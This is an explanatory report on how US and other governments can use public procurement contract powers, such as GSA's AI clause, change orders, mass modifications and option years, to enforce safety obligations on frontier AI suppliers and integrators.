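# Public procurement contract powers as a tool for enforcing safety obligations on AI suppliers

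## How governments buy frontier AI and why a public contract is different

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from private suppliers. The US rules for it are decades older than modern AI, and they give the government powers that ordinary customers rarely have, such as ending a contract simply because it no longer wants it or barring a company from future government contracts. Federal agencies now use these rules to buy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) from a small group of companies that has included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

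A contract for an AI model can contain safety obligations, which require the supplier to prevent, test for, report or repair harmful behaviour, misuse or insecurity of the model. Whether the supplier meets them depends partly on the government's leverage, meaning its ability to make a supplier do something it otherwise wouldn't, because refusing would leave the supplier worse off than complying. In military AI, contracts already set many of the rules that statutes might otherwise set. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this regulation by contract and thinks it inadequate, in part because a contract binds only the parties that signed it. Identifying the parties to an AI contract often takes some research.

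### Four routes into an agency

The simplest route is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for federal contracts, which supplies standard clauses. A contracting officer has the legal authority to sign, change and end the contract for the government. When an agency buys a product or service that is also sold to the public, it can use a lighter set of clauses known as commercial terms, and most AI services qualify. The Department of Homeland Security licensed face-matching software for airports this way, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), in which GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a FAR contract can take two years to award.

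Agencies in a hurry can order from a price list instead. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates prices and terms in advance and lists the products on its Multiple Award Schedule, from which other agencies can order. GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) explained that agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms without the schedule. GSA's OneGov programme also negotiates discounted deals for the whole government. These orders are still FAR contracts, but someone else has settled most of the terms before the agency orders, which can limit what the agency can require of the vendor. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that they used an existing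 contract to meet a deadline for an AI planning tool, and then could not require the vendor to test it after award.

An other transaction agreement takes the purchase outside the FAR, and the parties negotiate nearly all of its terms, including remedies. Congress allows certain agencies to sign these agreements. DAU's *Other Transactions*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, describes their use for research, prototypes and follow-on production, often with companies that find ordinary defence contracting too burdensome. ACC (2025) lists the procurement laws that do not apply to them, including the FAR itself and the Contract Disputes Act. Fiscal law and the rules on procurement integrity still apply. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The government can negotiate safety tests or inspections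 that no standard clause provides, but if its negotiators leave out a remedy, no default clause supplies one.

The remaining way for a government to buy AI is through an integrator, a company that builds another company's model into a system and sells that system to the government. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, even though Anthropic also had its own agreement with the department. Sometimes the agency has not asked for AI, as when GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot with it because the vendor offered one as an extra.

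### Who has a contract with whom

Suppose a benefits agency buys a claims-processing system from an integrator. The integrator licenses a frontier model from its developer and runs the system on a cloud company's servers. The agency has a contract with the integrator, but not with the developer or the cloud company.

| Contract | Who signs it | What the agency can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main contract | Agency and integrator | Enforce it directly |
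| Model licence | Integrator and developer | Press the integrator to enforce it |
| Hosting agreement | Integrator and cloud company | Press the integrator to enforce it |

If the model behaves dangerously, the agency can withhold money from the integrator, but the integrator may not know how the developer trained or tested the model. The developer knows, but it has no obligations to the agency under the main contract. The usual fix is a flow-down, a clause that the main contractor must impose on its own suppliers. Even then, the agency normally enforces the duty through the integrator, which must be willing to risk a dispute with a company whose model its product may depend on.

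Restrictions also pass along this chain in the other direction, from the developer to the agency. A developer's usage policy, which limits what customers may use the model for, binds the integrator through the licence, but it reaches the agency only if the integrator passes it on. Tillipman points out that a developer's direct agreement with the government may therefore not determine how the military uses its model in the field.

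Agencies can buy the same AI product through different supply chains. Under the OneGov agreement with OpenAI that GSA announced in September 2026, they can order ChatGPT directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. The company that supplies the AI may therefore not be a party to the agency's contract. Earlier that year, GSA had drafted a clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that accounts for this. In the draft, "Contractor" means only the company with the direct contract. A separate term, "Service Provider", covers a company that supplies the AI without being a party, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted.

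### What a public buyer can do

Many of the government's powers under commercial terms come from a single standard clause, the FAR's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023). The most unusual is termination for convenience, the right to end a contract even if the supplier has not breached it. If an agency ends a one-year, $12 million subscription after four months, and the work is spread evenly, it owes $4 million plus any reasonable charges the supplier can show resulted from the termination. A private customer who had not negotiated an exit would probably also owe damages for the supplier's lost profit on the remaining eight months.

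For the contracts it manages, GSA uses a modified version of the same clause, *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023). Under this version, federal law also applies instead of any state or foreign law named in the supplier's standard agreement. The supplier can change its terms after award only if the change is not material, and it may not suspend or revoke the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. That last limit is a real concession, because software companies commonly reserve the right to cut off customers who break their rules.

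Unlike a private customer, which can only stop its own purchases, the government can also exclude a supplier, barring the company or its product from future government contracts or from other contractors' government work.

In return, the supplier gets paid if the government ends the contract for convenience. If the government instead ends it for cause, claiming a breach, and the claim proves wrong, the termination is treated as one for convenience and the supplier is paid on that basis. Many traditional contracts also let the government order changes by itself, but commercial terms require both parties to agree in writing to any change. An agency that discovers a new danger halfway through a contract may therefore have to ask the supplier to accept a new duty.

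These clauses are changing. Nearly every agency has adopted interim rewrites of the FAR, and the officials who maintain it proposed formal replacements for its commercial-buying rules in September 2026, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The wording in a particular contract may therefore differ from the codified text.

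### Keep working, claim later

Under the Contract Disputes Act, a supplier in a dispute with the government submits a claim to the contracting officer, who issues a decision. If the supplier rejects the decision, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. It normally has to keep working while the dispute is pending. According to Tillipman, the remedy is usually money and takes months or years to obtain.

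This duty to keep working during a dispute has a limit. Defense Acquisition (2025), the Pentagon's procurement magazine, distinguishes disputes "under" a contract, for which a clause provides a remedy, from disputes merely "related to" it, for which no clause does. The basic disputes clause requires continued work only during disputes under the contract, so an agency that wants to cover both kinds must choose a broader alternate version. A developer that believes an agency is misusing its model might argue that the basic duty doesn't cover its complaint. GSA's version leaves much less room for that argument because it requires a supplier that thinks the agency is in breach to keep performing while it pursues a claim.

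A supplier's duty to keep working during a dispute helps a government enforce safety obligations. If an agency rejects a model update for failing a test that the contract required, and the supplier thinks the test was unfair, the supplier still has to serve the agency while they argue about who pays. But the same duty binds a developer that wants to stop a use it considers dangerous. The developer can claim money afterwards, but that doesn't stop the use.

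Other transaction agreements have no such default. The parties can adopt a disputes procedure modelled on the Act, write their own, or leave the matter vague.

Other countries give public authorities some of these powers in different ways. In France, most public contracts are administrative contracts with their own body of law. The authority can modify or end them in the public interest even if the contract doesn't provide for it, though it generally owes compensation. A British department deals with its supplier largely under ordinary contract law, so it would have to negotiate for powers over an AI supplier that a French ministry has by default. It can end a contract without a breach only if the contract gives it that right, although the Procurement Act 2023 adds a right to terminate in some cases, such as when a supplier becomes liable to exclusion. EU procurement law mostly governs how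 authorities award contracts, how far they may alter them without a new competition and when they may exclude bidders, while national law covers much of the rest.

### Protecting the buyer and protecting everyone

Some safety obligations protect the agency buying the AI, such as keeping its data secure and giving accurate answers. Others protect people outside the contract. For example, a developer might promise to test its model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons; protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft; or report serious incidents wherever they happen.

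Contracts protect the buyer more easily than other people because the standard remedies apply to what the buyer receives. Under commercial terms, the government can inspect or test a service offered for acceptance and have the supplier redo faulty work at no extra cost. The supplier also warrants that the service is fit for the purpose described in the contract. But if a thief copies a developer's model weights, the agency's chatbot still works as well as before, so the contracting officer has nothing to reject unless the contract contains a separate promise about securing the weights.

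A contract may also begin too late to govern the conduct that matters most for public safety, because a developer trains a general model for the whole market and may finish testing it before an agency places an order. GSA's final AI clause, in force since October 2026, has an easier aim, which Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes as safeguarding government data.

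The two kinds are not entirely separate. An enemy who steals the weights of a model that an army relies on can study it for weaknesses, so the army has a buyer's reason to care about theft. A government can also make wider duties a condition of sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI developers, treats procurement policy as a middle ground between industry-wide mandates and doing nothing, and recommends that governments require their frontier suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. It also acknowledges that some frontier developers do not sell to government agencies, which no contract wording can change.

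### When a power gives leverage

A contract power gives the government leverage if the government can detect a breach, can act without the supplier's consent, and would lose less than the supplier if it acted. A power that fails any of these conditions is much weaker than its wording suggests.

Breaches of an AI contract are hard to detect, even for agencies that want to find them. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist, and all five agencies in GAO's review reported trouble finding technical experts. Agencies also tend to buy AI as a service, so the supplier often runs the model and holds most of the evidence about it.

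A government's power to act without the supplier's consent depends on the terms of the original contract. FEMA could not add a testing duty later. Officials on the Maven programme, which uses AI to identify potential targets in imagery, told GAO that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because their early contracts lacked clear requirements. They have since been adding performance metrics before awarding follow-on contracts.

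Comparing losses is a rough proxy for what the supplier expects to happen if it refuses, which nobody outside the negotiation can measure well. The supplier's choice also depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a required safety test costs a supplier $8 million, and losing the contract would cost it $20 million in profit. If the government has a 25% chance of noticing a skipped test, skipping it costs the supplier an expected $5 million, so cheating saves money. At 50%, the expected loss is $10 million and running the test is cheaper, provided the supplier believes the agency would really cancel the contract.

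That belief can be hard to sustain when the agency needs the model. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. Because of this, the Post reported, the administration would use government powers to keep the model until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the commanders to stop using it.

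## What AI contracts now require of suppliers

A government can hold a supplier only to promises that are in the contract. For US civilian agencies, many of those promises now come from the General Services Administration's AI clause (552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation). GSA published a first draft in March 2026, a heavily revised draft in June and the final text at the end of September, and its contracting officers had to start using the clause by 19 October. During the revisions, GSA dropped a term that would have stopped suppliers from refusing government requests on the basis of their own usage policies. Most of the remaining safety duties require the supplier to give the agency information, and few require it to make the model safer.

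### The White House purchasing memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires agencies to test an AI system and assess its likely effects before using it for something high-impact, such as deciding who gets a benefit. In a companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. These duties fall on agencies, but an agency can't assess a model without information from the supplier, so it needs contract terms that oblige the supplier to provide that information.

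In July 2025 an executive order added a political requirement that agencies buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow "unbiased AI principles". That December, OMB told agencies in memo M-26-04 to write the principles into their contracts.

GSA's March draft drew on all of this. It required suppliers to provide documents that agencies could use in their impact assessments, allowed only American AI, and copied the unbiased AI principles. It also required suppliers, at the government's request, to make commercial efforts to implement any AI directives that OMB issued during the contract.

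### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The March draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Such "any lawful use" terms let the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The draft would have reinforced this licence by barring the system from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model.

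The ban's one limit was that suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, and they can also add filters that block requests or answers. On a natural reading of the draft, suppliers could have kept the trained refusals but would have had to switch off any filter that enforced only their own policy. For example, an army biodefence laboratory might lawfully ask how a mutation would help a virus spread. A developer might block that question for every customer because the answer would also help someone building a weapon. Blocking it for the laboratory would probably have breached the contract.

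GSA released the draft during a dispute over very similar wording. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the Pentagon had reportedly given Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", and that all federal agencies had been ordered to stop using the company's technology. GSA's draft would have put a similar term in ordinary civilian contracts, although an agency and its supplier could have agreed to revise the licence in an individual order.

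*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) noted that the June draft withdrew the licence. This also removed the ban on refusals, which was part of the licence. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. Without these two terms, a supplier has much more room to keep its usage policy in a government contract. The final clause still overrides any conflicting supplier terms, so a company could not use its terms of service to avoid the notices described below.

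### How the comments changed the text

GSA had planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in a routine update that spring. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA postponed the clause to a later update and extended the comment period to 3 April. The June draft drew more than 75 further comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics, whose complaints included the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Civil-liberties groups also objected to the principles.

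| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | AI systems in general | LLMs that process government data | Products with an LLM as a material feature, if they handle government data |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for whoever supplies the AI | Flow-down to four kinds of company in the LLM supply chain | Flow-down to AI subcontractors that handle government data |
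| Political neutrality | Unbiased AI principles set out in full | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Screening according to risk | Foreign-control rules, with flow-down exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |

Some of the changes closely match particular comments. Tillipman had proposed a test for when records of an agency's AI use reveal how the government works, and the final clause contains a definition much like it. Nvidia had argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final flow-down rule roughly follows that principle. GSA did not grant Palantir's request to withdraw the whole clause.

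The unbiased AI principles show how hard it is to write a duty about a model's behaviour. The March draft required commercial efforts to ensure that a system was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A contracting officer would have had to decide which answers broke that rule. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman said the later changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

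Under GSA's final text, suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request, and the government may still check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text was much better balanced, but said it still left officials some room to coerce a vendor. A promise that a model will be "safe" would have the same weakness unless the contract also named a test and a passing score.

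### How GSA put the clause into force

An agency usually changes its acquisition regulation by proposing a rule, taking comments and issuing a final rule. A class deviation lets it depart from the existing regulation for a whole category of contracts before finishing that process. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains how GSA is using deviations to rewrite its regulation. Contracting officers may use the new wording immediately and must use it from a listed date. The wording stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

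The new text applies to solicitations that GSA issues on or after the effective date, and contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled the AI clause for its 6 November update to the Multiple Award Schedule.

This route is much quicker than a formal rule, which is useful when models change every few months. It also makes the duties less permanent, because GSA could rescind or replace the clause the same way. A supplier deciding whether to build an expensive reporting system has to allow for that. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, will follow, but GSA has set no dates for it. The agency doesn't expect to publish line-by-line comparisons of its old and new wording, and Koses encourages the public to use AI tools to compare them.

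### Which suppliers it reaches

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products if an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor that uses an LLM only on its own internal systems. The airport face-matching software in GAO's review is not an LLM, so the final clause would not cover a similar purchase through GSA, although the March draft's broader wording could have. The clause does not apply to the chatbot that came with GSA's building-maintenance software if the agency doesn't need or use its LLM, but it could apply once staff start typing government information into the chatbot.

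GSA wrote the clause for its own government-wide contracts, such as the Multiple Award Schedule. The Defense Department's July 2025 agreements with four AI companies are separate, so any similar duty in them depends on what the department negotiated.

The flow-down terms changed in each version. The March version held the contractor responsible if the company supplying its AI broke the clause. The June draft would have applied the requirements to the entire LLM supply chain, including developers with no direct government contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. PSC called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model.

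Under the final clause, the contractor must pass the requirements to a subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the LLM, but only if that company also handles government data. Suppose the benefits agency's integrator builds a claims system on a frontier model. If the integrator sends claimants' records to the servers of the model's developer, the developer handles government data and the clause applies to it. If the model runs on a cloud company's servers and the developer never sees the records, the clause may cover the cloud company but not the developer.

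Nvidia's principle makes sense for privacy, because a company that never receives the records cannot leak them. It works badly for a safety obligation because the developer decides how to train the model and which safeguards to include, whether or not it sees a claimant's file. The integrator remains responsible to the agency, but it can only report what it knows about those decisions.

The integrator must also use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. It can show that it has complied by providing records of that vetting and the subcontractors' own attestations, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency that relies on these documents may therefore be relying on what a developer says about itself.

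### Notice when guardrails weaken

The duty closest to AI safety requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its output materially more biased, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The wording quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) applies only to a "material change". The contractor is the first to judge whether a change is material, since the agency usually can't see it.

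The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what negative effects the contractor found. Most customers learn less when a company updates a model under the same name. But *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven-day deadline runs from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning. If a developer updates a model on 1 March and the contractor discovers on 20 March that it now gives dangerous answers, notice is due by 27 March, when the agency may already have used the weakened model for 26 days.

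Some delay is unavoidable, because developers often discover side effects only after a release. But a developer that deliberately loosens a filter knows about the change beforehand and could warn its customers. The March draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before bringing in a new AI supplier, but it did not require advance notice of a planned weakening of the guardrails.

### Time to test a replacement

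Developers regularly retire old models, and a new one may behave differently on the same task. The final clause therefore requires the supplier to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use both models before the switch, for at least 30 days if the new model is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. The agency can run its usual cases through both and compare the results. But a testing period alone doesn't oblige the supplier to keep the old model running if the new one fails.

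An integrator often doesn't control when a model is retired. When another company retires it, the integrator has five business days to pass on the notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire that version on 30 November, giving developers 61 days' notice. An integrator that took all five business days would have told its agency on 7 October, leaving the agency 54 days, which is enough for a 30-day trial if its tests are already prepared.

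### Incidents, oversight and records

The March draft required suppliers to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and to the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours. Suppliers then had to send daily updates until they resolved the incident and, if it involved government data, keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. The definition of an incident came from federal information-security law, which concerns threats to information and computer systems. It would clearly cover a hacked chatbot account, but would be a poor fit for a case where a model gave a member of the public useful instructions for making a weapon, with no break-in or misuse of a system.

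The final clause also requires contractors to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. This helps with detection, because a contractor that hides a violation commits a further breach. The requirement does not cover conduct that breaks no term of the clause, so its value depends on how much the clause requires.

To allow human oversight, the March draft required that the government be able to supervise the system, intervene and trace what it had done. These abilities are especially useful for AI agents, which may search files, call other software and pass work between models before giving an answer. The supplier had to provide a summary of these steps, including which model handled a request and why, and which sources the system retrieved.

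According to Zava, the final clause narrows the record to steps the system performs and records. The record must be available through a documented software interface that includes an audit trail for administrators. If the product lacks a required feature when the agency signs, the supplier can make best efforts to build it and offer an interim method. The clause warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An investigator could use it to establish that an agent opened a particular file, but not why the agent opened it.

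Documentation duties have a similar limit. Under the March draft, an agency could ask for a model's known limitations, performance figures and system card (the developer's description of the model and its tests), but the supplier only had to hand over "existing commercial documentation". A supplier that had never tested a model for some danger would not have had to run the test. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets.

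### Dangerous capabilities and stolen weights

The March draft contained no duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and it did not require a developer to protect the weights of its general model from theft. The accounts of the final clause by Wiley, Will and Zava describe no such duties either. This fits the clause's focus on government data, but an agency worried about either danger should write its own term.

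Some other provisions come close. The government may run its own automated safety tests on the model, and an agency can request the system card, which may include the results of any tests for dangerous capabilities that the developer has already run. The March draft also treated any version that a supplier customised for an agency as the government's confidential information, and the final clause requires the supplier to delete "fine-tuned model weights" when the contract ends. A supplier could therefore be contractually required to protect an agency's customised version but not the general model underneath it, which would be at least as useful to a thief.

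The incident rules might cover theft of the general model's weights, because the legal definition of an incident is not limited to government data. Even then, the agency would get a report only after the theft, and would have no promise about how well the developer must guard the weights.

### Europe, Australia and California

European public buyers can add the EU model contractual clauses for AI to their contracts. The clauses are voluntary and come from a community of public buyers that the European Commission supports. One version is for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems. The high-risk version requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how the system works, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet agreed standards of accuracy and cybersecurity.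 The main contract has to cover matters such as payment and liability.

These duties go further than GSA's because the supplier must manage the system's risks as well as report problems. They still cover only a particular system with a stated purpose. A buyer using them for a benefits chatbot could demand a low rate of wrong answers about eligibility, but would not normally ask whether the underlying model can help design a pathogen. The AI Act addresses that danger directly by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not a government buys them.

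Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for federal buyers. They cover both AI systems that an agency buys and suppliers' use of AI in other work for the government. For example, an agency can use them to control whether a consultant drafts a report with AI. GSA's final clause generally does not regulate a contractor's internal use of AI.

California is relying more on what companies declare about themselves. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order N-5-26 directed state officials to develop certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. A certification can be quicker to introduce than detailed contract duties, and it gives the state a written statement to check later, but the state learns little from it about dangers the form does not mention.

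### What agencies have actually signed

Template clauses for AI offer no protection until a buyer puts them in a contract. An agency that uses standard IT terms instead may still have a remedy for a data breach or a service that stops working, but those terms are much less likely to require notice when a developer retrains a model or removes a safeguard, because ordinary software contracts rarely needed to cover either.

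The FEMA and Maven purchases in GAO's review also had gaps. Officials later wanted testing or weekly deliverables that the contracts did not require. GAO recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

GSA's clause should make the FEMA problem less common, because an agency ordering an LLM from a new schedule contract will get the notice and evaluation terms without having to draft them. An agency that wants more, such as a dangerous-capability test before each major update, still has to ask for it before signing.

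## Changing the terms during a contract

Suppose a federal agency signs a two-year, $10 million contract for a frontier model without requiring dangerous-capability tests. A year later, it wants the supplier to test each major new version before the agency's staff start using it. The tests would cost the supplier $400,000 over the remaining year. Under a traditional US contract, the agency could probably order the tests and settle the price afterwards. Under commercial terms, which agencies can use for most AI services, it would need the supplier's agreement.

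### How a change order works

Traditional fixed-price contracts contain a changes clause, numbered 52.243-1 in the FAR. The interim rewrite of the regulation, *FAR Overhaul*, renumbers the rules around this clause but keeps the clause.

The process starts when the contracting officer signs a written change order. Other officials have no authority to change the contract, so an email from the agency's head of AI safety asking the supplier for the tests is not a valid order. A supplier that thinks the email changes the contract must notify the government in writing. The contracting officer can then confirm the change, cancel it or reply that nothing has changed.

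Once it receives a valid order, the supplier must do the changed work, even if the two sides have not agreed a price. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, however, it can stop when it reaches the contract's funding limit. The supplier normally has 30 days to claim an equitable adjustment, which alters the price or schedule to reflect the change. If the tests reasonably cost $400,000 and a fair profit is 10%, the price rises by $440,000. If the two sides disagree about the amount, the supplier keeps working and brings a claim.

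Under the overhauled rules, a contracting officer generally can't sign a modification that raises the price until someone certifies that the funds are available. The officer should also agree on the price before signing where possible, or at least on a ceiling price if the change could be expensive and there is no time to negotiate.

The clause also limits what the officer can change. In a services contract, the officer can change the description of the services and the time and place of performance. A test before each new version could plausibly count as part of the description. In a supply contract, the officer can change the specifications only of goods made specially for the government. A model sold to the general public doesn't qualify, so even a traditional contract might not authorize the order if the agency had bought the model as a product.

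### Changes that go too far

A change order must stay within the general scope of the contract. An order that goes far beyond that scope is a cardinal change, which puts the government in breach. The supplier can then refuse the work and claim damages. But if a court later decides that the change was within scope, the supplier was wrong to stop and may face termination for cause. Many suppliers therefore do the work and claim the money later.

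The US Court of Claims considered an extreme case in *Edward R. Marden Corp. v. United States* (1971). An aircraft hangar collapsed shortly before the builder finished it, and the government made the builder rebuild it. The builder blamed the government's specifications. The court treated the rebuilding as a cardinal change, even though the builder delivered the same hangar, because the court looked at all the work required and not just the finished building.

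That reasoning matters for AI safety because many safety duties add work without changing the product. A $400,000 set of tests on a $10 million contract is probably within scope. An order to protect the weights of every model the developer owns against theft by a foreign intelligence service might cost more than the whole contract, and the developer would have a good argument that it never agreed to a job of that size. No fixed percentage determines when a change becomes cardinal.

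Competitors can also object to a change, even one the supplier accepts, because work outside the original scope normally requires a new competition. In *AT&T Communications v. Wiltel* (1993), a rival telephone company challenged GSA's decision to add faster circuits to AT&T's contract for the federal long-distance network. The appeals court sided with GSA because the contract was broad and provided for improvements in technology. An agency buying AI can make later changes easier to defend by stating in the original solicitation that it expects to update its safety tests as models improve.

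### Why commercial terms need the supplier's signature

Under the standard commercial clause, 52.212-4, the terms can be changed "only by written agreement of the parties". This rule was paragraph (c) of the clause and is now paragraph (d) in the overhauled version, which appears in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026). The contracting officer in the example can ask for the tests, but the supplier may refuse or demand $2 million for them without breaching the contract.

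An agency could try to negotiate a stronger changes paragraph before signing. The overhauled rules allow it to tailor this paragraph, but only to reflect customary commercial practice, and software companies don't customarily let a buyer add duties without their consent. To include a clause that the commercial rules don't list, the agency needs a formal deviation or an instruction in its supplement to the FAR. Putting the tests in the description of the service is much easier, and that description takes priority over the standard clauses if they conflict.

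Other transaction agreements also have no default changes clause, so adding a new duty normally requires the supplier's consent. This requirement can protect existing safeguards as well as block new ones. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement by consent in 2026, whereas Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" terms that the Pentagon wanted to add to their existing agreements. If the Pentagon could have changed those agreements on its own, Anthropic's refusal would have had little legal effect.

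### The supplier can still change the model

A developer can change how its model behaves without amending the contract or getting the agency's signature. It can retrain the model, loosen a filter or send some requests to a cheaper version.

Government contracts restrict changes to a supplier's written terms. The Environmental Protection Agency's version of the commercial clause, *Contract terms and conditions—commercial items (far deviation)* (2021), lets the supplier make only immaterial revisions on its own, as GSA's version does. A revision is material if it changes the government's rights or obligations, raises the prices the government pays, lowers the overall level of service or limits another government right in the contract. Both sides must sign a material revision, and the agency can ignore a new term that conflicts with a material part of the contract.

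A developer might therefore need the agency's consent to rewrite its terms of service to permit weaker safeguards, but might not need it to weaken the safeguards without changing the terms. The agency's remedy would depend on whether the contract describes how the model must behave. If the contract requires the model to refuse 99% of a set of dangerous requests, an update that cuts the figure to 80% makes the service defective. If the contract only requires access to "the current version" of the model, the updated model is probably what the agency agreed to buy.

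GSA's final AI clause narrows this gap a little. Will reported that the government's right to run its own automated tests covers "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency with this clause could start testing for help with biological weapons in the thirteenth month without amending the contract. But the agency would have to design and run the tests itself, and the right to assess a model does not on its own require the developer to delay an update until the agency has finished.

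### Changing every schedule contract at once

GSA has a stronger position when it wants to change the Multiple Award Schedule, because it can send every supplier the same amendment, called a mass modification. Each supplier still has to accept the amendment, which satisfies the rule on written agreement, but a supplier that refuses risks losing its place on the schedule.

GSA used a mass modification to add the overhauled FAR clauses to existing schedule contracts and gave suppliers 90 days to accept, according to JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover*. In spring 2026, it planned to allow 60 days for the AI clause. The law firm Bradley (2026) thought 60 days was too short for a company that had not already listed its AI systems and compared its vendors' licences with the clause. It advised suppliers to negotiate any exceptions before accepting, because they probably could not do so afterwards.

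GSA's contracting officers can grant exceptions, but they often refuse. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), if a supplier doesn't accept a modification, GSA may reject the supplier's own requests to modify its contract, such as adding a new product, and may decline to extend the contract. GSA has also threatened to block new orders until suppliers accepted a modification, as it did with the Covid-19 vaccine mandate for contractors.

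A mass modification can also change orders that agencies have already placed. When the government introduced a contract clause on "DEI discrimination", GSA told its contracting officers that modifying a master contract would change the existing orders under it, as long as the modification stated this explicitly. If GSA's contracting officers chose to add the AI clause to existing contracts and worded the modification the same way, an agency halfway through an order would gain the new notice and evaluation terms without negotiating.

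The agency in the example could not send a mass modification itself. It would have to persuade GSA to add dangerous-capability tests to the clause for every covered supplier. GSA's AI clause took effect more than seven months after its first draft, so a similar process would use up more than half of the year left on the agency's contract.

The company that accepts the modification may also be unable to carry it out. Many schedule holders are resellers or integrators. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, written for companies that sell through GSA, argued that these firms can't compel AI developers to disclose how their models work or how they test them, and warned that some companies would leave the government market instead. As a trade association, the coalition has an interest in saying so, but an integrator with one small government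 order does have little power over a frontier developer. It may sign to keep its other schedule sales and hope that the agency never asks for the test results.

### Refusing to extend the contract

Agencies often sign for one year with options to extend. An option lets the government alone decide whether to extend the contract, on terms the supplier has already accepted. If the two-year contract in the example is one year plus an option year, the agency's request is well timed, because the supplier must either accept $400,000 of testing or risk losing $5 million in revenue.

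The agency should get the supplier to sign an amendment adding the safety terms before it exercises the option. An option is an offer that the government must accept as written, so a notice extending the contract "provided that the supplier tests each new version" would not bind the supplier to either the extension or the tests. If the contract runs for two fixed years, the agency has no option to use as leverage and would have to threaten to terminate for convenience instead.

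GSA's own options come up less often, because a schedule contract typically runs for five years, with three five-year options. If GSA extended a supplier's contract a year ago, the supplier can ignore a threat not to extend it again for several years, though the threat to block new orders would still worry it.

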